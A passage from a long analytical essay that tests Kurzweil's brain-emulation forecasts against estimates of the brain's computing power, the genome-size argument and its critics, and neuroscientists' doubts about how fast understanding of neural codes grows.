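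He measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a basic arithmetic step on numbers in a form of scientific notation. He allows between 1 and 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. One operation is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, and 100 leaves room for effects that unfold over time. Multiplied by the spike counts, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He finds it plausible that the same range covers learning and the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

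Landauer's principle sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase roughly 10²² bits per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

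Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ is above Carlsmith's central figure, so on this evidence he did not clearly underestimate the brain's computing power. But Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. All these estimates also assume that an ordinary computer can do what a brain does, which supporters of quantum theories of mind deny.

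### What dendrites can compute

Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model whether a neuron fires. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold, and the dendrites only carry the inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites can also produce spikes. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

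Albert Gidon and colleagues looked for dendritic spikes in human brain tissue. Surgeons had removed the tissue from patients with epilepsy or, in some cases, brain tumours, according to *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020) describes the team's study of pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex. Spiking continued when the researchers kept sodium out of the dendrites but stopped when they blocked calcium, Medical Xpress (2020) reports. They had found a new type of calcium spike. Unusually, it was largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*.

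A dendrite that stops responding when its input is too strong can compute "exclusive or" (XOR). It responds to input X or input Y alone, but not to both at once. A single artificial neuron that adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute XOR with any choice of weights. Computing it with such neurons takes a network with at least one intermediate layer.

The XOR result came from a computer model built from the team's recordings, and nobody has shown that a working brain uses this computation. According to an article republished by ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, cautioned that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species or about how they operate when the whole brain is active. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) likewise describe differences between species as a possibility raised by the first human recordings.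 *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* reports later simulations in which the response rose steadily with the input until the researchers added the right calcium channels to the model.

These findings count against Kurzweil's view that most of a neuron's complexity is life support. They weaken his estimate less, because a computer can perform XOR in only a few operations. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a more general reason to expect that simulating dendrites requires only modest computing power. Dendrites branch like a tree, so the number of places where they can transform their inputs cannot exceed the number of inputs.

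Carlsmith gives an example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, counting one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinearity. Modeled without dendrites, the neuron takes 1,010 operations. Adding ten dendritic branches that each transform the sum of 100 inputs raises the total to only 1,120. However, both models process every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's main budget counts operations only when spikes arrive. If the dendrites need continuous updating, they could raise that budget a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

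### A deep network for one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a neuron as a whole. They fed random input to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. For comparison, they did the same with a simple neuron that only sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, for which a network with a single hidden unit was enough.

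Imitating the realistic neuron required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose effect depends on the local voltage and lasts for tens of milliseconds. With these receptors removed from the neuron, a network with one layer of 128 units did about as well. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own centre, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons.

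Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10⁵ calculations per second for each neuron, a hundred thousand times less. If simulating every neuron required such a network, simulating the brain would require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The true figure is probably much lower. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound because a smaller network might suffice. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network, with 9.2 million parameters, nearly reaches its best performance with only four layers. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) then matched a detailed layer 5 neuron simulation using a different kind of model with only a few thousand parameters. If each of 5,000 parameters requires two operations every millisecond, simulating a neuron takes 10⁷ operations per second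 and simulating the brain takes 10¹⁸. That is a hundred times Kurzweil's working figure but a tenth of his upper one.

Even 10¹⁸ may be too high, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex, and most of those are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. Researchers also disagree about how precise a model of a neuron must be. In a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues, which Carlsmith lists, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed model neuron. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, such earlier work looked at average firing rates, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted individual spikes. Neuroscientists still disagree about when exact spike timing matters. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not in all.

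Such a network may also need far more computing power to imitate a neuron than the neuron itself provides. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can. The energy limit supports his point, because at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second the brain could erase only about five bits per operation, far fewer than ordinary floating-point arithmetic uses. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a better test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

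Human neurons seem to be more complex than the rat neuron in the experiment. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by Segev and London, reports that networks of any given depth imitate human layer 2/3 neurons less accurately than rat ones. The human model can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for the rat model. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives average total dendrite lengths of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents for the same layers. These roughly twofold differences would probably raise an estimate based on rats by a small factor.

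### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil claimed that even large errors in this estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. The delay equals the number of extra doublings in computing price-performance multiplied by the doubling time. A thousandfold underestimate would take ten extra doublings to make up. That would take ten years if price-performance doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumed. It would take about 17 years at the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, and 25 years if price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, the slower pace Epoch AI found for graphics chips in general.

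The table gives the approximate year in which $1,000 would buy computing power equal to each estimate for the brain. It starts from Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, when $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Doubling every year | Growth of 49% a year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
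| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | 2032 | 2037 | 2043 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory model for every neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2039 | 2049 | 2059 |
| Kurzweil, every nonlinearity | 10¹⁹ | 2042 | 2055 | 2067 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2050 | 2068 | 2087 |

Kurzweil is right that as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially, no finite error in estimating the brain's computing power can prevent computers from matching it. But he forecasts particular years, and at the current growth rate the choice of estimate moves the date by four decades. If growth slows or stops, the same error could determine whether computers match the brain at all, which is what Vinge feared.

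The $1,000 threshold matters less to governments and large companies, because they can buy more hardware. Carlsmith notes that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. That is above his plausible range. Kurzweil's forecast that a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 was close, since Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011.

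### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Kurzweil predicted in both 2001 and 2005 that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. Checking this requires choosing a numerical precision, because a chip can do more calculations per second on shorter numbers. Epoch AI's figures imply that $1,000 bought roughly 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers in mid-2023. This is about 1/300 of the 2005 figure for the brain and 1/600 of the 2001 figure.

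Lower precision might be enough. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collected for the precision of synapses and cell voltages are below 8 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be sufficient. AI chips typically run about twice as fast at that precision, which still leaves a shortfall of at least a factor of 150. Kurzweil's forecast was wrong by his own measure, and no reasonable choice of precision can explain the whole error.

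Moravec used a similar method and succeeded where Kurzweil failed, largely because he set a target a hundred times lower. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. By 2009 he had become more cautious and thought it would take another 20 or 30 years, as Grace (2015) reports. His first forecast now looks about right, since $1,000 buys around 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The match is loose, because AI chips reach such speeds only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks need, and Moravec was counting general computer instructions.

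### Memory and software

A computer that matches the brain's speed may still lack its memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The V100, an AI chip that Carlsmith uses as an example, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for a whole brain. But it has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapses would take more than 3,000 V100s. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths needed for a large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

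A machine's computing capacity does not show whether anyone has the right program to run on it. Operations per second measure how much arithmetic the machine can do, and the figure is the same whether it is holding a conversation or adding random numbers. Kurzweil accepts this, and wrote in 2001 that the hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability.

But more computing power can help people find the program. In a 1998 discussion on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec argued that early AI researchers had gone wrong by imitating only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and stores of knowledge. He thought computer power set the pace of AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress would then speed up greatly if a few researchers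 got supercomputers and the rest were fired.

Machine learning has since given Moravec's view some support, because training uses computing power and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training a program takes far more computing power than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer just powerful enough to run a humanlike program could therefore be far too weak to train one in a reasonable time.

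In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil acknowledged that without the right software a powerful computer is "just an extremely fast calculator". He expected much of this software to come from the brain itself. Within thirty years, he expected scientists to have a complete map of the brain and mathematical models of how every region works.

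## Whether the genome shows that the brain is simple

Kurzweil thinks that reverse engineering the brain is manageable because the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which by his calculation holds less information than Microsoft Word. In 2010 this argument led to a public quarrel with a biologist, but the two men were mostly answering different questions.

### From base pairs to lines of code

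DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each has four possible forms, so it carries two bits of information. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported Kurzweil's arithmetic for Wired in August 2010:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes

after lossless compression: about 50 million bytes

half of that for the brain: 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code

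Lossless compression shortens a file without discarding any information, mainly by storing repeated passages only once. Kurzweil (2007) gave the example of Alu, a sequence that he said occurs 300,000 times in the genome. The last step converts bytes to lines of code, at 25 bytes per line. Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

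A plain list of the brain's connections would be vastly longer. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, worked out its size. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, and the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections:

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

This leaves out the strength of each connection, and it is already 18 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes.

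Kurzweil's figures for the gap between the brain's design and its mature complexity have varied. In 2001, he put the initial design at about 100 million bytes and wrote that the brain's complexity grows more than ten million times as it interacts with the world. He put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* and at twelve million in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). A blog comment quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* describes the brain as at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said it was a billion times simpler, and he repeated that figure in the 2007 talk. But his other figures in that talk, thousands of trillions of bytes for the state of a mature brain and 50 to 100 million for the design, give a ratio somewhere in the tens of millions, not a billion.

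The compression step is also doubtful. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox*, recognizable repeats make up 46% of the human genome. Even if they took no space, the remaining 54% would fill about 390 million bytes, and compression programs can barely shrink DNA that does not repeat. Kurzweil's 50 million makes more sense as an estimate of the functional part of the genome. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, or about 75 million bytes. The error barely weakens his argument, because even the uncompressed genome is some 600,000 times smaller than the list of connections.

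### The quarrel of August 2010

The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, attacked the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He wrote that it contains a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote, and in his view the program is the organism's whole development.

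Myers used proteins as examples, including RHEB, which helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists could not have worked that out from its sequence of 184 amino acids. They had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. Myers added that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. This is unfair to Kurzweil, because it applies the average compression of the whole genome to a gene that contains few repeats. At two bits per base pair, the instructions for RHEB take 138 bytes. Myers's main point, which does not depend on the number, was that anyone who wanted to derive a brain from DNA would have to simulate all of development, down to the behaviour of each protein.

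Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete account of its functions. Predicting a protein's folded shape, which he called an essential first step, may have advanced faster than he expected. By the end of 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, but knowing a protein's shape still leaves much unknown about what it does in a cell.

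Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He said he had mentioned the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He also said that he had forecast success within two decades, not one. His 2001 essay supports him on the main point, since it takes its data from brain scans and cites the genome only as a reason to expect a lot of repetition in them. Still, Ganapati reports him as saying that the design of the brain is in the genome, which is easy to read the way Myers did.

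The reply also argued that the brain is simple because much of its structure repeats. The cerebellum, a region that helps control skilled movement, contains a module of four types of neuron that repeats about ten billion times. The cortex has a more complicated module that repeats about a billion times. In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil had estimated that the design of the whole cerebellum takes up a few tens of thousands of bytes.

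Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, then rejected the appeal to information theory. He argued that if initial information starts a process and later interactions keep adding more, the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. Nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Myers accepted that similar elements recur throughout the cortex, but wrote that each pyramidal neuron is also as unique as a snowflake and that the genome does not specify the differences.

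The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He thought Myers was too harsh but agreed more with him than with Kurzweil. His main target was Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella argued that no brain exists prior to that interaction, since the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. He also argued that the brain's modules do not simply repeat, because each copy has its own pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. Kurzweil's account fits the primary visual cortex fairly well, since a grid of neurons there corresponds to the field of view, but Novella thought this was the easiest case and a poor guide to the regions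 that handle abstract thought.

### Description length and the interpreter

Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, but a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. In 2007 Kurzweil gave the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image produced by repeating one tiny formula. He thinks the genome relates to the brain as the formula relates to the image.

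A program needs a machine to run it, and the same object may have a much shorter program on one machine than on another. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that the difference never exceeds a constant:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + C

Here K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that output x on machines A and B, and C is the length of a program that makes A behave like B. C is the same for every x, but it may be large. If B has a film in its memory, a single bit might be enough to make it play the film, but the program that makes A behave like B has to include the whole film.

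The genome produces a brain only with the help of a cell, a growing body and a surrounding world. *On Programs and Genomes* (2011) states that the complexity of development is less than the combined complexity of the genome, the system that interprets it and the environment. Myers was therefore right that the genome is not a complete description of the brain. How much this weakens Kurzweil's argument depends on how much complexity the interpreting system and the environment add.

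The cellular machinery that interprets the genome probably adds little information. Kurzweil considered the chemical marks that control genes and the machinery that builds proteins, and thought they would not change the order of magnitude of the estimate. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) gives a reason to agree. The same cellular machinery builds organisms of vastly different complexity from different genomes, so it can hold little information specific to the human brain. Cells also make most of that machinery from instructions in the genome, so counting it separately would count much of it twice.

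The environment does supply information. Myers's comparison with the processor works here, because a person's knowledge comes from experience much as a processor's games come from programmers. *A nonclassical symbolic theory* estimates that describing an untrained brain takes megabytes, while describing a highly trained one takes terabytes. According to Ganapati, Kurzweil had already conceded this point by saying that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it.

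Novella goes further and holds that experience shapes the brain's basic layout as well as its contents. But children develop working eyesight in both deserts and cities. If almost any normal surroundings are enough, an engineer has to provide them for the artificial brain but does not have to discover any particular information in them. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) estimates that nature and nurture each contribute only gigabytes of information, while a list of all the brain's connections would take a petabyte. It attributes the rest to self-organization.

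Chance accounts for many of the differences between Myers's snowflakes. Random events during growth make the description of any particular brain longer, but different random events would also have produced a working brain. Identical twins, for example, have differently wired brains that both work. So the genome limits the description length of the simplest working brain, but not of any particular person's brain. Myers was right that nobody could recreate Kurzweil's own brain by copying one module a billion times. But someone building a generic brain needs only a rule for how the copies should vary, and Kurzweil had included random variation in his 2007 summary of the cerebellum's design.

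Kurzweil therefore has the stronger argument about the amount of information. The figure of 50 million bytes is unreliable, and the interpreter should be counted too, but neither correction brings the design anywhere near trillions of lines of code.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador starts from much the same arithmetic as Kurzweil, so the argument is hard to dismiss as an outsider's mistake. He calls the mismatch between the genome and the wiring a "genomic bottleneck". The roundworm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem, because it has only 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of all possible connections between them would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold 200 million. The human genome has no room for such a table, so it must contain rules for wiring. A rule can be very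 short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a simple grid of any size.

The total amount of DNA sets only an upper limit on the length of the rules. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin suggests that organisms can more or less be ranked in complexity by how much DNA they need. But Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has over 40 times as much DNA as a human. Much of that DNA presumably has nothing to do with the fish's complexity.

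Growth helps turn the genome's rules into wiring. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive list of a mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, but considers this an overestimate of the information required, because such a list could also describe wirings that no growing brain could produce. As cells divide, related cells end up near one another with similar patterns of active genes. These patterns form gradients across the tissue, and the paper proposes that axons follow these gradients.

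Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that performs a task well. They used two artificial neural networks, a large one that performs the task and a small one that acts as its genome. Given the labels of two neurons in the large network, the small one returns the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the result, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the generated network performed with no further training. Guessing would score 10% on each task.

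| Task | Size of the large network | Compression | Score without further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million parameters | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On a simple video game, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. In a simulation of a running animal, ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while networks that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally, though the compression was only about fivefold. But rules from the digit task did not help a network recognize clothing, and on the photographs compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster.

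These results show that a network can be both useful and highly compressible, as Kurzweil's argument requires, but the compression is still far below the factor of several hundred thousand between the human genome and the brain's wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues expect the ratio to improve with size, because the smallest possible genome network in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The parameter count also leaves out the labelling scheme and the software that expands the small network into the large one, which together act as the interpreter. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that stores a range of probable strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value, which allows for chance variation, as in real development.

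*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that bears on Novella's point about modules. The researchers built networks from identical copies of one small module and gave them memory tasks, such as reporting whether the last several digits contained an odd number of ones. Earlier work had shown that the links between modules could not also be copies and that each had to be different, as Novella would have expected. But a small network could generate all of the links. It hardly grew as the tasks became harder, whereas training the links directly meant learning 6,400 more connections for each added module of 80 neurons. So varied links may follow a compact rule, at least in networks this small.

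### A short program can be hard to find and slow to run

The length of a program gives little idea of how hard it is to discover. A common type of encryption key is only 16 bytes long, yet nobody can find one by trying every possibility. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given object. Evolution found the rules for the human brain, but by Zador's account this took countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

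The bottleneck experiments illustrate the difference on a small scale, because the shorter description took more work to find than the longer one. An ordinary network learned the digit task in about 20 passes through the training images. To find the compressed version, Shuvaev and colleagues needed 500 cycles, each using a sixth of the images. That is about 83 passes, plus the work of fitting the small network in each cycle.

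Kurzweil expects scientists to examine working brains rather than search blindly. The genome gives him good reason to think they will find regularities, but it doesn't indicate how long that will take. Scientific American objects that neuroscience and genetics have mostly revealed deeper levels of complexity. That is compatible with a compact genome, since a few rules can have consequences that take generations to understand, but it counts against his timetable. *Complex computation from developmental priors* still calls it a mystery how development turns a genome into working circuits.

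Even a short program can be hard to run. Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. That instruction fits in a sentence, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation. The genome may be similar. Its instructions act on molecules, so a computer that followed them literally would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo. Even for an adult brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a simulation in chemical detail are at least a billion times the 10¹⁶ calculations per second on which Kurzweil based his dates.

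He would answer that engineers can skip the chemistry and write rules for whole circuits. They may well be able to, and those rules may be short. But the genome's size guarantees a short program only for a machine that does the work of cells. A program for a computer that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second might have to be much longer than a million lines.

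## Brain data and brain understanding

Kurzweil expects scientists to find the brain's rules by scanning working brains and modelling what they see. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, part of a survey of AI forecasts by the research group AI Impacts, lists his reasons for thinking they will succeed in time. In 2005 he argued that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models of the brain follow soon after the data. His critics in neuroscience mostly accept that the data are growing exponentially, but they doubt that understanding is growing as fast.

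### Exponential data, linear insight

David Linden gave the clearest version of this objection in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, had by then studied the cellular basis of memory for 28 years. He agrees with much of Kurzweil's case, including that computers, microscopes, brain scanners and DNA sequencers have improved exponentially, and that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system. He also expects neuroscientists to solve the brain's long-standing mysteries eventually, with technology playing a central part. But he thinks that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with gaining insight, and that insight remains on a "stubbornly linear trajectory".

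Linden's first example is genetics. By 2011, researchers had sequenced quite a few human genomes and those of the mouse, rat, fly, zebrafish and rhesus monkey, and the cost was falling exponentially. They learned that gene duplication is more common than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than predicted, with more complicated regulation. Linden considers these findings important but not revelatory. Nobody could tell from the finished sequence what makes humans unique, or how a fertilized egg becomes a newborn. He credits small-scale science with the deeper discoveries, such as how chemical marks on DNA silence genes.

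Linden's example from neuroscience is the Allen Brain Atlas, a set of microscope images that maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. He calls it a wonderful tool that has produced few "Eureka!" moments. He thinks the same of better brain scanners.

Kurzweil also cites the genome, as a case where specialists failed to foresee how fast their own tools would improve. He was right about the pace of sequencing, but as Linden points out, the sequence did not explain the organism. If brain scanning follows the same course, Kurzweil will have his scans on time but not the models he expects to build from them.

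The neuroscientist Christof Koch was harsher in a 2013 review of Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*, which Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes at length. Koch agreed that data about the brain accumulate exponentially, but wrote that "our understanding increases sublinearly", meaning that its growth is slowing. He pointed out that basic questions David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had posed about the circuits of the cortex in 1962 were still open 50 years later. Koch was then chief scientific officer of the institute that produced the Allen Brain Atlas, so he had little motive to belittle large data sets.

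Both men relied on examples they chose rather than measuring understanding. A database may help mostly by saving time in thousands of ordinary experiments, none of which produces a "Eureka!" moment. Linden was also writing only eight years after the Human Genome Project ended, a short time in which to judge what biologists can learn from a genome.

### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, gives a reason why insight might lag. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who funded the institute behind the atlas, wrote it with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent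 from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

They argued that understanding the brain in detail by that date would require a massive acceleration of brain science, because researchers had only begun to understand it. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, they said, since even a good scan is of little use without knowing how the parts behave. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. They expected AI research to run into the same difficulty.

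Allen and Greaves gave two reasons to expect no acceleration, one of which was that science advances irregularly. In the extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work with unpredictable flashes of insight, and occasional new paradigms that make scientists re-evaluate what they thought was settled. This is a good argument against a smooth curve that ends in 2045, but it also weakens their own forecast that the singularity will be "a very long time coming", because nobody can predict when the next insight will arrive.

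The other reason was the complexity brake, their claim that understanding a natural system gets harder the more is learned about it, as researchers need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer's billions of identical transistors. They hold that evolution and the environment have individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain, and that closer study keeps revealing more variation. Kling thinks the brake also applies to cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers replied that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. A good theory can replace many separate facts, which would ease the brake for a time.

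Even if the brake is real, its effect depends on how fast the cost of an insight rises. Suppose better tools double the total effort that scientists can put in each year. If every insight costs twice as much as the one before, the first n insights cost

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

and each doubling of effort pays for about one more. Insight then grows linearly, just as Linden reports. But suppose instead that the nth insight costs n² units. The first n insights then cost about n³/3, so their number doubles every three years. Progress is three times slower than the progress of the tools, but it is still exponential. Allen and Greaves give reasons to think costs rise, but none to think they rise as steeply as in the first case.

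Kurzweil published a rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), the following week. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, because the article cites only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and does not address the book's arguments. His main answer to the brake was that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for every structure and circuit in the brain. Kurzweil has also argued that modeling a pancreas does not require simulating every component of every cell, and that it is enough to understand one insulin-producing cell and then a large group of them.

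The size of the genome counts against the claim that evolution refined each circuit separately, but a weaker form of the complexity brake still holds. In the same review, Koch counts hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, connected by elaborate wiring rules that neuroscientists "only discern darkly". A few hundred cell types and their rules would fit easily into a genome, but could still take generations to work out. The pancreas is a poor comparison because physiologists knew that its cells regulate blood sugar before anyone tried to model them, whereas neuroscientists do not know what a module computes in most of the cortex.

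### What the spikes carry

They also lack the neural code, the rule or rules by which the activity of neurons carries information. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) distinguishes three candidates. In a rate code, the information lies in how often a neuron fires. To find the rate, an experimenter counts the spikes in a window of time and divides by the window's length:

r = (number of spikes in the window) / Δ

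where Δ is the length of the window. A timing code also uses the moments at which the spikes occur, such as the delay before the first spike, the intervals between spikes, or whether several neurons fire together. In a population code, the information is spread over many neurons with broad, overlapping preferences, so that no single cell is decisive.

A neuron's spikes can carry far more information if their timing matters as well as their number. Suppose a neuron fires five spikes in a tenth of a second. Under a pure rate code, only the number of spikes carries information. If the exact millisecond of each spike also matters, the same five spikes can form about 75 million different patterns. The brain can use that capacity only if neurons repeat their timing reliably and the cells that receive the signal respond differently to different patterns.

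Some neurons in the cortex fire with the same timing when the same stimulus is repeated. *On the Contraction of Excitable Systems* (2025) gives a mathematical account of when this happens. In some conditions, a strong enough influence from the input makes a neuron's starting state irrelevant. Two copies of the neuron that start differently soon fire in step, and their spike times reliably record the input. In other conditions the copies stay out of step, so the exact times mean little and the average firing rate is a better description. On this account, the same cell could encode information in its spike times or its average rate, depending on its input.

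These codes are therefore compatible, and the brain may use all of them in different places, which leaves a modeller with much to find out about each region. The choice of code also affects learning. In one well-studied form of learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fires first, often by only a few milliseconds. A model that keeps only firing rates lacks the timing information needed to apply this rule.

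A second difficulty is that the code seems to change. For decades, neuroscientists assumed that the response to a familiar stimulus would stay much the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes the study by Driscoll and colleagues that did most to upset this assumption. They recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Over the following days and weeks, individual neurons gradually changed where in the maze they fired most. A decoder, a program trained to interpret the neural activity from one day, did worse the further it was tested from that day, even though the mice ran the maze as well as before.

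This is called representational drift, and *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists reports of it from areas that deal with smell, hearing, vision, movement and memory. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes a test of whether subtle changes in the animals' behaviour caused the drift. Researchers tethered mice to a robotic headstage that recorded their position, speed, acceleration and the forces they applied. If behaviour caused the drift, it should have been greatest at the points in the maze where behaviour changed most, but it was uniform along the maze.

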